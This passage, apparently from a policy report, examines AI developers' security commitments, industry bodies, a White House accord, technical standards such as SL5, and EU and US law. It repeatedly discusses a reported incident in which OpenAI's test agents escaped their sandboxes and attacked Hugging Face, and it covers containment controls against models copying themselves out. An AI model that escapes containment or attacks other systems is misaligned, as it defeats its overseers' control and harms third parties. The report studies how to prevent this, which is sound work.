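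The incentives also differ from those in the two-firm example, where a firm wants to protect itself once its partner does. Suppose that containing the agents properly costs OpenAI 16, and reduces its own expected losses by 5 and Hugging Face's by 30 (these figures are also invented). The two companies together would gain 19, but OpenAI would lose 11, however well Hugging Face protected itself. Good security at Hugging Face therefore gives OpenAI no reason to contain its agents, especially if containment also means falling behind competitors. OpenAI would need some other reason, such as having to pay for the damage. The 5 may be too low, because the incident forced OpenAI to stop all work with the research model and rebuild part of its infrastructure, but OpenAI learned of these losses only afterwards.

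The model also understates what Hugging Face could do, because it treats a firm's own protection as useless against a breach that arrives through another firm. OpenAI's agents entered through exposed credentials and flaws in the handling of uploaded data, not through a trusted connection between the two companies. Any other attacker might have found the same credentials and flaws. Hugging Face has since closed those flaws, and could have done so earlier without OpenAI's help. But it could not have inspected OpenAI's sandboxes, and until 20 July it did not know that OpenAI's test was connected to the attack.

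## Voluntary commitments, the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

OpenAI had little financial reason to protect Hugging Face from its agents. Developers can try to create such reasons themselves by promising how they will behave. They have made such promises in company safety frameworks, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and, since September 2026, in an accord with the White House.

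The important difference between these commitments is who can object when a company breaks one. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes. An industry body could in principle expel a member. A company that breaks a pledge to a government risks its standing with a large customer and possible regulator, even if no court would enforce the pledge.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

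In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

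Eleven of the twelve frameworks include commitments to protect model weights. The table compares nine of the twelve as they stood in December 2025, with the larger AI developers first.

| Developer | Commitment on model weights | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Those in RAND's levels |
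| Microsoft | Encryption, restricted access and simulated attacks for high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| OpenAI | Six groups of practices, including access management and auditing, for highly capable models | None |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and whatever protection is feasible and "commercially practicable" | None |
| xAI | Standards that xAI says it already meets | A motivated attacker without state backing |
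| G42 | Four levels that rise with a model's capability | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups |
| Magic | Access controls and separation of systems, based on RAND's advice, once its models prove dangerous | Non-state attackers, "eventually" states |
| Cohere | A list of current controls, such as multifactor login, outside attack tests and bug bounties | Insiders and outsiders, with no level of skill given |
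| Naver | None | None |

Google DeepMind's commitments are the easiest to judge because they use RAND's security levels. The company recommends only SL2 for a model that could help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical or biological weapons. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or dishonest employees. Google may well exceed SL2 in practice, but it has not committed to doing so.

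OpenAI's commitments are harder to judge. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, criticizes OpenAI for listing sensible themes without saying which attackers it means to stop, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had met its standard. The blog guesses that the themes amount to SL2 or slightly better.

Some smaller developers make promises at least as strong as those of larger ones. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, says that at its second security level even state-sponsored attackers would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. That would require at least SL4 on RAND's scale, which Anthropic says no frontier developer has reached, yet G42 calls it an intermediate safeguard. G42 probably worded this carelessly, and such a strong promise is worth little unless someone checks it.

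Cohere, a Canadian developer, promises much less than G42, but an auditor could check in a few days whether it requires multifactor login and pays for reports of flaws. That makes its list of commitments more useful to a customer than G42's levels.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, will bring in its stronger measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at dangerous tasks. By then it would already hold weights worth stealing, and it would have to build defences against professional attackers with whatever staff it had.

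We can also learn little from these companies about the sixty-person laboratory. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42 are large businesses that don't lead in AI, so Magic is the closest match. A company with no security staff would have trouble writing a credible framework, because nobody there would know what it could safely promise.

Several large developers also made their safeguards conditional on what competitors do. AI Lab Watch quotes OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it may adopt them only if others do. The developers are open about competitive pressure, but these clauses make their frameworks least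 protective when a rival is careless.

### Grades that mostly leave security out

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each domain from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results.

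Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI a C+, while DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

None of the 37 indicators has information security in its title. The nearest is "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", one of six in the domain on risk assessment. Reviewers could also have considered the protection of weights when they graded how a company treats the risks it identifies, but the published grade would combine that with everything else. Readers therefore can't infer from Anthropic's B− whether a crime syndicate could steal its weights.

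The index is an even weaker guide to security because its evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Hacktron and Cathedral broke into the two leading companies. Its method also doesn't include inspecting anyone's systems. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, which is a reasonable way to measure openness but doesn't measure how well they are protected.

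The index is more useful for judging whether frameworks bind the companies that write them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and did not always make clear who had the authority to decide. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework.

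### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for safety. Its founding announcement limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. It also publishes freely available papers on good practice.

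The Forum's entry rules exclude most of the sector, including companies that build products on someone else's model and platforms such as Hugging Face, because they do not develop frontier models. The sixty-person laboratory might qualify, but it would need to spare someone to take part. Non-members can read what the Forum publishes, but they benefit from warnings shared privately among members only if a member passes them on.

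Even an open exchange would probably not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had the information in June but didn't recognise it as a warning, and an agreement to share warnings can't help in that case.

In December 2026 the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If the Forum writes those standards, the companies under audit will have helped decide what counts as passing, though they may also be the only ones who know enough about such systems to write a sensible test.

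*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation would improve on the Frontier Model Forum only if it admitted smaller developers and could punish large ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’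 accord*.

Each signatory promised four layers of checks:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

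All six signatories had already published safety frameworks. The accord's main addition is a common commitment to outside auditors and board committees. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frameworks, have not made that commitment, and neither have Magic, Cohere, G42 or Naver.

The accord has no legal force and, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that expects one to pass has some reason to keep its commitments now, in the hope of a more lenient law.

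In October Trump created a task force, led by Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to carry out the policy (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its officials met the signatories on 3 December, with Elon Musk's SpaceX attending in place of xAI. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the dates they agreed.

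By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. The milestones also set no date for finishing or publishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it learning what its auditor found.

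Auditors may also be hard to find. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the strong auditing regimes some lawmakers want, and that training more could take longer than many realise. Six of the world's richest companies will now be looking for such people at once, so smaller developers that also wanted audits would probably have to wait or settle for less experienced auditors.

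In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. The accord at least has a public text that any company can copy.

### Whether the audits cover security

The auditors will examine one part of security and can ignore most of the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms at length. The quoted terms list cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area in which companies should monitor their models' capabilities. They do not mention model weights, company networks, staff vetting or theft.

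The promise to stop models from hacking other systems does concern a security problem. If the accord had been in force in July 2026, an auditor should have asked whether OpenAI's sandboxes could contain its agents and whether anyone would stop a test after an alert. Such an audit would have been more useful than METR's investigation, whose remit did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs.

But an auditor could do all of this without learning that a company's code repository was open to an intruder or that an engineer could copy its weights. The promised controls don't cover the Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins or Ding's theft from Google. A thorough auditor might check for such weaknesses anyway, since a thief who takes the weights also escapes every control on how the model behaves. The signatories could write weight protection into their minimum standards in January, but they are not obliged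 to.

The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can choose its own examiner and agree with it on what to test. Favorable reports on two companies might therefore mean quite different things, and neither company could rely on the other's report when deciding how much to spend on its own protection.

### Why a company might not move first

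AI Lab Watch offers an explanation of why such promises stop short of the strongest security:

1. Systems that greatly speed up AI research will be dangerous if a state can steal them, and most of the benefit of protecting them requires SL5.
2. A company cannot switch to SL5 at the moment it needs it, because preparation takes a couple of years unless the company spends a prohibitive amount.
3. SL5 would be very costly, above all because it would slow development.
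4. A company that accepted this cost alone would become less competitive.
5. Companies cannot prove to one another how secure they are, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners.

No company will therefore adopt SL5 by itself, and strong security needs coordination. The claims about cost and time are the least certain part because, according to a footnote, they are impressions from conversations with security people. These claims are consistent with Brianna Rosen's view that such security could slow development.

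An example with invented figures illustrates the argument. Two identical developers each choose strong or basic security. Strong security costs a developer 2 in staff and equipment. If only one developer has it, that developer releases its models later and loses 10 in business to the other. A developer with basic security expects to lose 4 from theft of its model. Its rival expects to lose 3 from the same theft, because the thief can then compete with both of them.

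| One company's gain or loss (illustrative) | Rival has strong security | Rival has basic security |
|---|---|---|
| Company has strong security | −2 | −15 |
| Company has basic security | +6 | −7 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is 8 better off with basic security than with strong security, whatever the other does, so both choose basic security and lose 7 each. If both had chosen strong security, each would have lost only 2.

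This problem is harder than the earlier example of two firms that could infect each other. Subsidising one of those firms was enough, because the other then wanted protection too. Here, one company's caution gives its rival a chance to get ahead, so someone would have to change the incentives of both.

The table leaves out harm to the public, because neither company would pay for it.

### Replies to the argument

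One reply is that theft hurts the company too. The example accounts for this, but perhaps not enough. Choosing basic over strong security saves a company 2 and is worth another 10 in competition, so strong security is worthwhile once the company's own expected loss from theft exceeds 12. The loss could be that large for a company whose value depends on its lead.

This reply works best for ordinary crime. An extortionist who steals weights or customer records makes sure the company feels the loss, and both leading developers have paid for considerable protection against such theft. But a foreign intelligence service may use a stolen model quietly in a country where the company sells nothing. The company might never connect its later troubles with the theft, and so count the loss as close to zero. The reported ratings of about SL3 are what one would expect from companies that invest in security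 out of self-interest.

Customers might demand better security, but in the example they would have to reward it with business worth more than 8. A bank or hospital has good reason to ask how a developer protects its data, but little reason to care who else can run the model. Governments do have reason to care, and AI Lab Watch concedes that strong security might make a company the US government's preferred supplier. Even then, the customer needs a way to verify the developer's security claims. An audit that covered weights could provide that proof, so leaving them out of the accord also weakens the market incentive.

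Developers are probably right that their engineers know these systems better than any regulator, and government rules that dictated the design of a sandbox would soon be out of date. That matters for deciding who should write the details, but a company whose engineers know exactly which measure would stop a spy still loses 15 by adopting it alone. At OpenAI, the two employees who warned about monitoring knew the systems well, but their executives put the release schedule first.

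Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own, which is the best evidence against the argument. Anthropic stopped most new features in the spring of 2026 to work on security, and OpenAI later paused training and shelved a model. Incidents or an unusually dangerous model prompted these slowdowns, which were temporary, whereas SL5 would slow a company for as long as it held such models.

AI Lab Watch suggests that each company at least say what security it would adopt if it had no competitors. Anthropic came close in 2026 when it recommended SL4 to the industry without promising to reach it. Legislators can learn from such statements that a developer would accept a common rule, but the statements do not change the figures in the table.

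A penalty would change those figures. If the expected penalty for keeping basic security exceeded 8, strong security would be each company's better choice whatever its rival did. If an auditor caught only half of the offenders, the penalty for those caught would have to exceed 16. Under the accord, the penalty is embarrassment, which a company faces only if someone publishes the result.

For the sixty-person laboratory, the cost of staff and equipment may be the bigger obstacle. A fine would give it a stronger reason to hire people it cannot afford, and it might respond by closing, selling itself to a larger company or signing a promise it lacks the means to keep.

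## Common technical standards, from basic controls to Security Level 5

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls. They can build on published standards, which range from rules that almost any software company could follow to a draft standard for defending against the world's most capable intelligence services.

### General certificates and the AI baseline

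Business customers often ask a supplier for one of two general security documents, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks there, chooses controls, and pays an outside certifier to check that it does all this consistently. In a SOC 2 report, an American format, an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, either on one date or over several months. Companies often advertise SOC 2 as a certificate, though it is not one.

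Neither document specifies what kind of attacker to defend against or mentions model weights. An AI developer could certify the systems that hold its customer records and leave out the cluster where it trains its models. The certificate would be valid and useful to a customer worried about those records, but it would not be evidence that the weights were safe. Both documents do have an established industry of outside auditors, which the newer AI standards mostly lack.

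The British government has written a voluntary code of practice for securing AI systems. In April 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a specification that Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces to the public consultation on that code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that the specification had 13 principles, broken down into 72 items that a company can track. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI turned it into a full European standard that December, which also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw anything that conflicted.

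ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires a developer to keep an inventory of its AI assets, train staff in AI-specific threats, and develop models in a separate environment where people have only the access they need. The developer must also prepare and test a plan for incidents, and publish a policy for reporting flaws. Such a policy would have helped Wiz report the leaks it found.

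Under the ETSI standard's one short provision on model weights, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where the weights could be confidential. ETSI does not define "proportionate". It names attacks, such as poisoning training data, but not attackers, so a company cannot tell from the text whether to prepare for an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Companies that run AI systems may also weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, which is sensible only for losses they would bear themselves.

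### Overlays on the NIST catalogue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that American government agencies use. Many of its entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For instance, one control requires two people to approve certain privileged commands, but the organisation decides which commands.

An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation by selecting the relevant controls, filling in some of the blanks and adding guidance. A company that already follows the catalogue can then see what it has to do differently without reading a new standard.

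NIST is preparing a series of overlays for five uses of AI, including developing it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights among the components to protect. (The title changed in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) According to DHInsights, the overlay for developers would link the SP 800-53 catalogue to NIST's existing advice on writing generative AI software securely and to its draft guidance on misuse.

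In a January outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and meets the catalogue's moderate baseline, the middle of three. A company with no security staff would not meet these prerequisites, let alone the AI-specific controls. The moderate baseline also seems low for a company whose weights a foreign state might want. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption, so it may change.

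The work is behind schedule. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Campus Technology, 2025) reported that NIST planned to release a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026. That year ended on 30 September, and three weeks later the project's website had the January outline but no public draft. The outline covers predictive AI and gives two examples, forecasting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. The overlay for AI developers is third of the four planned. NIST hopes to finish all four in 2027, if it has the resources.

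### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on the same catalogue, meant to protect against the most capable states, the strongest attackers on RAND's scale. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit effort involving security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force thanks contributors including Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

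The 2026 edition, version 0.1, has 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security. Meeting all 43 would not be enough to reach SL5, because a company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The standard covers whichever models a company decides need SL5 protection, along with research and software that would help an adversary build similar models.

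The task force is mainly thinking of a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company's best models would be worth more for internal research than as products, so it might accept a network with no outside connections. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect every developer to be operating this way by then.

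Facilities, hardware and workforce come first because they take a long time to change. A company can change a software setting in an afternoon, but a windowless building that blocks radio signals may take years to plan and build. Chip makers have to put security features into a design before they send it for manufacture. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, while the standard calls for the AI chip to stay secure even if an attacker controls the host. A developer that asks for this feature after a chip goes on sale will have to wait for a later chip.

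Preparing early also separates the expense of strong security from the slowdown it causes, both of which discourage companies from adopting it. A developer could pay for buildings and staff now but keep working at full speed until it decides to switch to the stricter controls. It would still be paying for something its competitors might not buy, and it could postpone the switch indefinitely.

Three of the controls show what SL5 would demand in practice.

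The catalogue requires organisations to prevent data theft. SL5 also requires a hardware device that limits how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated network that holds the most sensitive models, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The standard lets the company set the limit.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company wants copying them to take at least a year. It would have to limit outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 words of plain text. That is enough for 200 AI agents to send out everything they write, if each writes 50 words a second. The company could support more agents by removing their reasoning and sending only the results, as the task force suggests. But the limit would be far too low for a public chatbot with millions of users. A thief who compressed the weights could also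 copy them in less than a year.

The same limit makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the enclaves are not allowed to connect directly over a network. Staff would have to carry encrypted disks between them. The task force says this may be unworkable for such training and asks for better ideas.

Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If work there goes on day and night, this takes about ten people, allowing for leave and sickness, which is twice as many as the single monitoring desk described earlier. That is a sixth of the staff at a 60-person developer, and all ten would need the top clearance.

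**Private vetting.** Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews them and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

A company can vet employees using only sources that are lawfully open to it, and the task force doubts that this is enough against a foreign state. Copying the government's clearance system would not work well either. Thiergart, who leads the task force, said in 2025 that official clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. The most ambitious standard in the field therefore leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough to meet it.

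### Know-how is harder to standardise

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect algorithmic insights, which can be extremely valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The RAND team identified 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts it consulted thought that human intelligence methods, which involve getting information out of people, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. Some employees unintentionally reveal insights in conference talks or conversations with friends.

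The main defence for research secrets is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. A standard can require a company to do this, but an outsider would struggle to decide who should know what, because nobody knows in advance which half-finished experiment will matter. Compartmentalisation also gets in the way of research, because researchers make progress by telling one another what they have tried. At the two highest levels, RAND's measures include restricting researchers' travel and communication, and RAND expects these to hurt productivity more than protecting weights at the same level would.

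Even the SL5 standard is less definite here, because it lets a company choose its building requirements based on whether it is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about theft of know-how. The full requirements forbid microphones in protected rooms and don't allow anyone to be alone in them. These rules would have made it harder to hide a recorder like the one at OpenAI, but only if OpenAI had treated an executive conference room as a protected area.

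Agreement is easier at the lowest security levels. RAND found that its first two levels for insights match security fundamentals and industry best practice, and impose little burden on daily work. A common standard at these levels would mostly codify what well-run companies already do, so they would have to change very little. The improvement would come from companies that have neglected the basics.

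### A sixty-person developer that meets the baseline

Suppose the sixty-person laboratory, with its private model near the frontier, meets every ETSI requirement and runs the model itself. The table compares the security this would provide with RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights.

| | What ETSI asks for | What RAND's benchmarks add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | "Proportionate" protection, and only the access each person needs | Weights on servers only (SL2); a restricted software interface to them (SL3) |
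| Dishonest employees | No vetting or monitoring of staff | An insider-threat programme (SL3) |
| Detection | Logs are compulsory, but analysing them is only recommended | Qualified people available at all times (SL2) |
| Failure of a defence | Tested plans for incidents and recovery | Two independent layers of security (SL3) |
| Expertise | Security training suited to each person's role | A team with experience of persistent, well-resourced attackers (SL3) |
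| Outside testing | Independent testers, recommended but not compulsory | Outside reviews (SL2); an elite group that tests the defences (SL3) |

Some of the gaps are at SL2, so a company can meet the baseline without being ready for one competent professional.

An engineer about to leave for a rival could exploit these gaps. Her job gives her access to the weights, so the rule about necessary access wouldn't stop her from copying them to a disk. The system would log the copy, but ETSI recommends rather than requires log analysis, so the laboratory would not breach the standard if nobody looked at the logs that month. At SL3, she would run experiments through an interface that prevented her from downloading the model, and someone would be responsible for noticing any attempt to get around it.

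The laboratory could close some of these gaps cheaply. Its own engineers could keep the weights off laptops and build a simple interface, perhaps in a few weeks, and it could limit direct access to six people. The experienced team and the elite testers would need funding every year. The insider-threat programme would also be expensive, and it would be awkward because whoever ran it would have to monitor colleagues and be monitored by someone else.

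If the laboratory also wanted level 3 protection for its insights, RAND's measures would include formally classifying data, separating network segments and checking suppliers. RAND thinks a company could probably do this while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. This seems more plausible for a firm with its own legal and personnel departments than for one with sixty people.

### Paperwork

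Critics often complain that security standards reward paperwork, and parts of ETSI's baseline could do so. For example, a company may use a poorly secured outside model if it documents its reasons, assesses the risk and adds other safeguards. A careful company would learn from doing this, but others could choose the model first and write the justification afterwards, as organisations below Nather's security poverty line probably would.

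The complaint also applies to the highest security level. Under the SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its facilities meet the requirements. The US government itself certifies the secure rooms on which the standard is modelled. The task force lists as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides some if the security chief can overrule the product teams, but very little otherwise.

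The best remedy is to require testable results. NIST's catalogue entry on data theft already calls for exfiltration tests, in which someone tries to get data out. If a tester manages to send a file the size of the weights out of the building, the developer fails, however good its documentation is. But the catalogue leaves the frequency of these tests blank, and the SL5 standard does not set one either. A revised edition of the standard could require a test every quarter by someone from outside the company.

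### Standards that age

AI changes faster than standards bodies normally work. NIST expects to need about two years from its first concept paper to finished overlays, and by then the developers it is writing for will have released several generations of models.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard treats misaligned AI models as a type of insider threat but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later revisions. Four months after it was published, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The standard's basic design has held up better than the task force's plan to add those measures later, because its network has no outside connections and would probably have kept the agents off the internet.

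Regular revision is the obvious solution, and work on the next version has begun. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes plans to work with NIST and the frontier developers to turn it into voluntary industry standards.

Some requirements are easier to revise than others. A company can replace its list of approved software every month, but it can't rebuild a shielded facility each time the standard changes from version 0.1 to 0.3. The requirements that take longest to meet therefore need to stay the same for longest, and the task force started with these. It took most of its building rules from existing government specifications for secure facilities, which reduces the risk of later changes, although it expects that AI data centres may need additions. The standard also requires companies to screen data for hidden attacks on models, but the task force concedes that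 no current method is good enough against sophisticated adversaries. A requirement like that should probably be in a separate document that the task force can update every few months.

### One bar for everyone

ETSI's baseline applies to any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model for use, from one person adapting a published model for a local shop to a laboratory close to the frontier. A provision on weights strict enough for the laboratory would be unreasonable for the shop's developer. The word "proportionate" avoids this problem because it leaves each developer to decide how strict its protection should be.

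Tiered standards would be more precise. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals on preventing anyone from hiding backdoors in AI models, recommends that NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for frontier developers. The second level of these standards would resist the attackers described in RAND's SL4, and the third would resist those in SL5. The proposal concerns tampering, but the same approach would work for theft.

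A company can put different staff and systems in different tiers. The SL5 standard has much looser requirements for employees who don't work with the weights, and it reserves its strictest software rules for the enclaves that hold the weights. Similarly, the sixty-person laboratory could hold six people and one cluster to SL3 and leave everyone else at the baseline.

Tiers would also make it easier to reward security. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a certain level. A data centre operator might value either more than a certificate.

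Deciding which company belongs in which tier is the hard part. A company that chooses its own tier will consider its own losses and its competitors' speed, as the developers in the earlier example did. Basing the tier on what a company's best model can do would be better, but a single training run could move a small developer up two tiers before its security was ready. Since developers usually plan large training runs months ahead, the tier could instead depend on the model a company intends to train, and the company would have to show before the run began that its protection was ready.

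## Whom the law covers in the European Union and the United States

Unlike a standards body, which can let developers choose how strict to be, a legislature has to decide which developers a rule binds. The European Union decides mainly by how much computing power was used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois also consider computing power, but they impose security duties only on companies with high revenue. The United States has no federal AI law, although members of Congress have proposed several.

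### Europe's duty to protect a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies, regardless of revenue, that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", roughly one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). The developer then has to notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

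Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate" or specify which attackers the protection must withstand. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, and suggest protecting algorithms as well as weights.

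The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show compliance. Article 55 still binds companies that don't sign, but they must show compliance another way.

Signatories commit to protecting a model well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Each writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now or soon will. The developer of one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect attacks by states, though the Code does not list them by name. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state operations from ASL-3, and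 might have to explain to the Commission why that is enough.

The Code's sample measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, and requiring multifactor login and explicit permission for access. A signatory would review those permissions at least every six months and check the backgrounds of people who hold them. It would also hire outside reviewers, have a team that responds to alerts, and take precautions against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The list is closer to RAND's SL3 than to ETSI's baseline, mainly because it includes measures against dishonest employees.

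The commitment exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download. The exemption is sensible because stealing such a model would give a thief little he could not get for free.

The Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways, for example through an exemption from some reporting commitments. The same applies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Neither group is generally exempt from the security measures, which are the expensive part of compliance for a company without security staff.

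Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the smaller developers Cohere and Aleph Alpha were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euractiv reported in August 2026 that the Commission had made its first requests to developers about their security practices.

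A developer can be fined for giving the Commission false or incomplete answers, which makes the answers more reliable than a company's blog post, but they are still the developer's own account. The Commission's power to evaluate covers access to the model, including its source code, but does not clearly let officials try to break into the developer's network. The Act also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and their weights may be among a company's most valuable.

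### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same structure. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

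| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a security duty | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Security duty | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The same | Publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Reportedly $3 million per violation |
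| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

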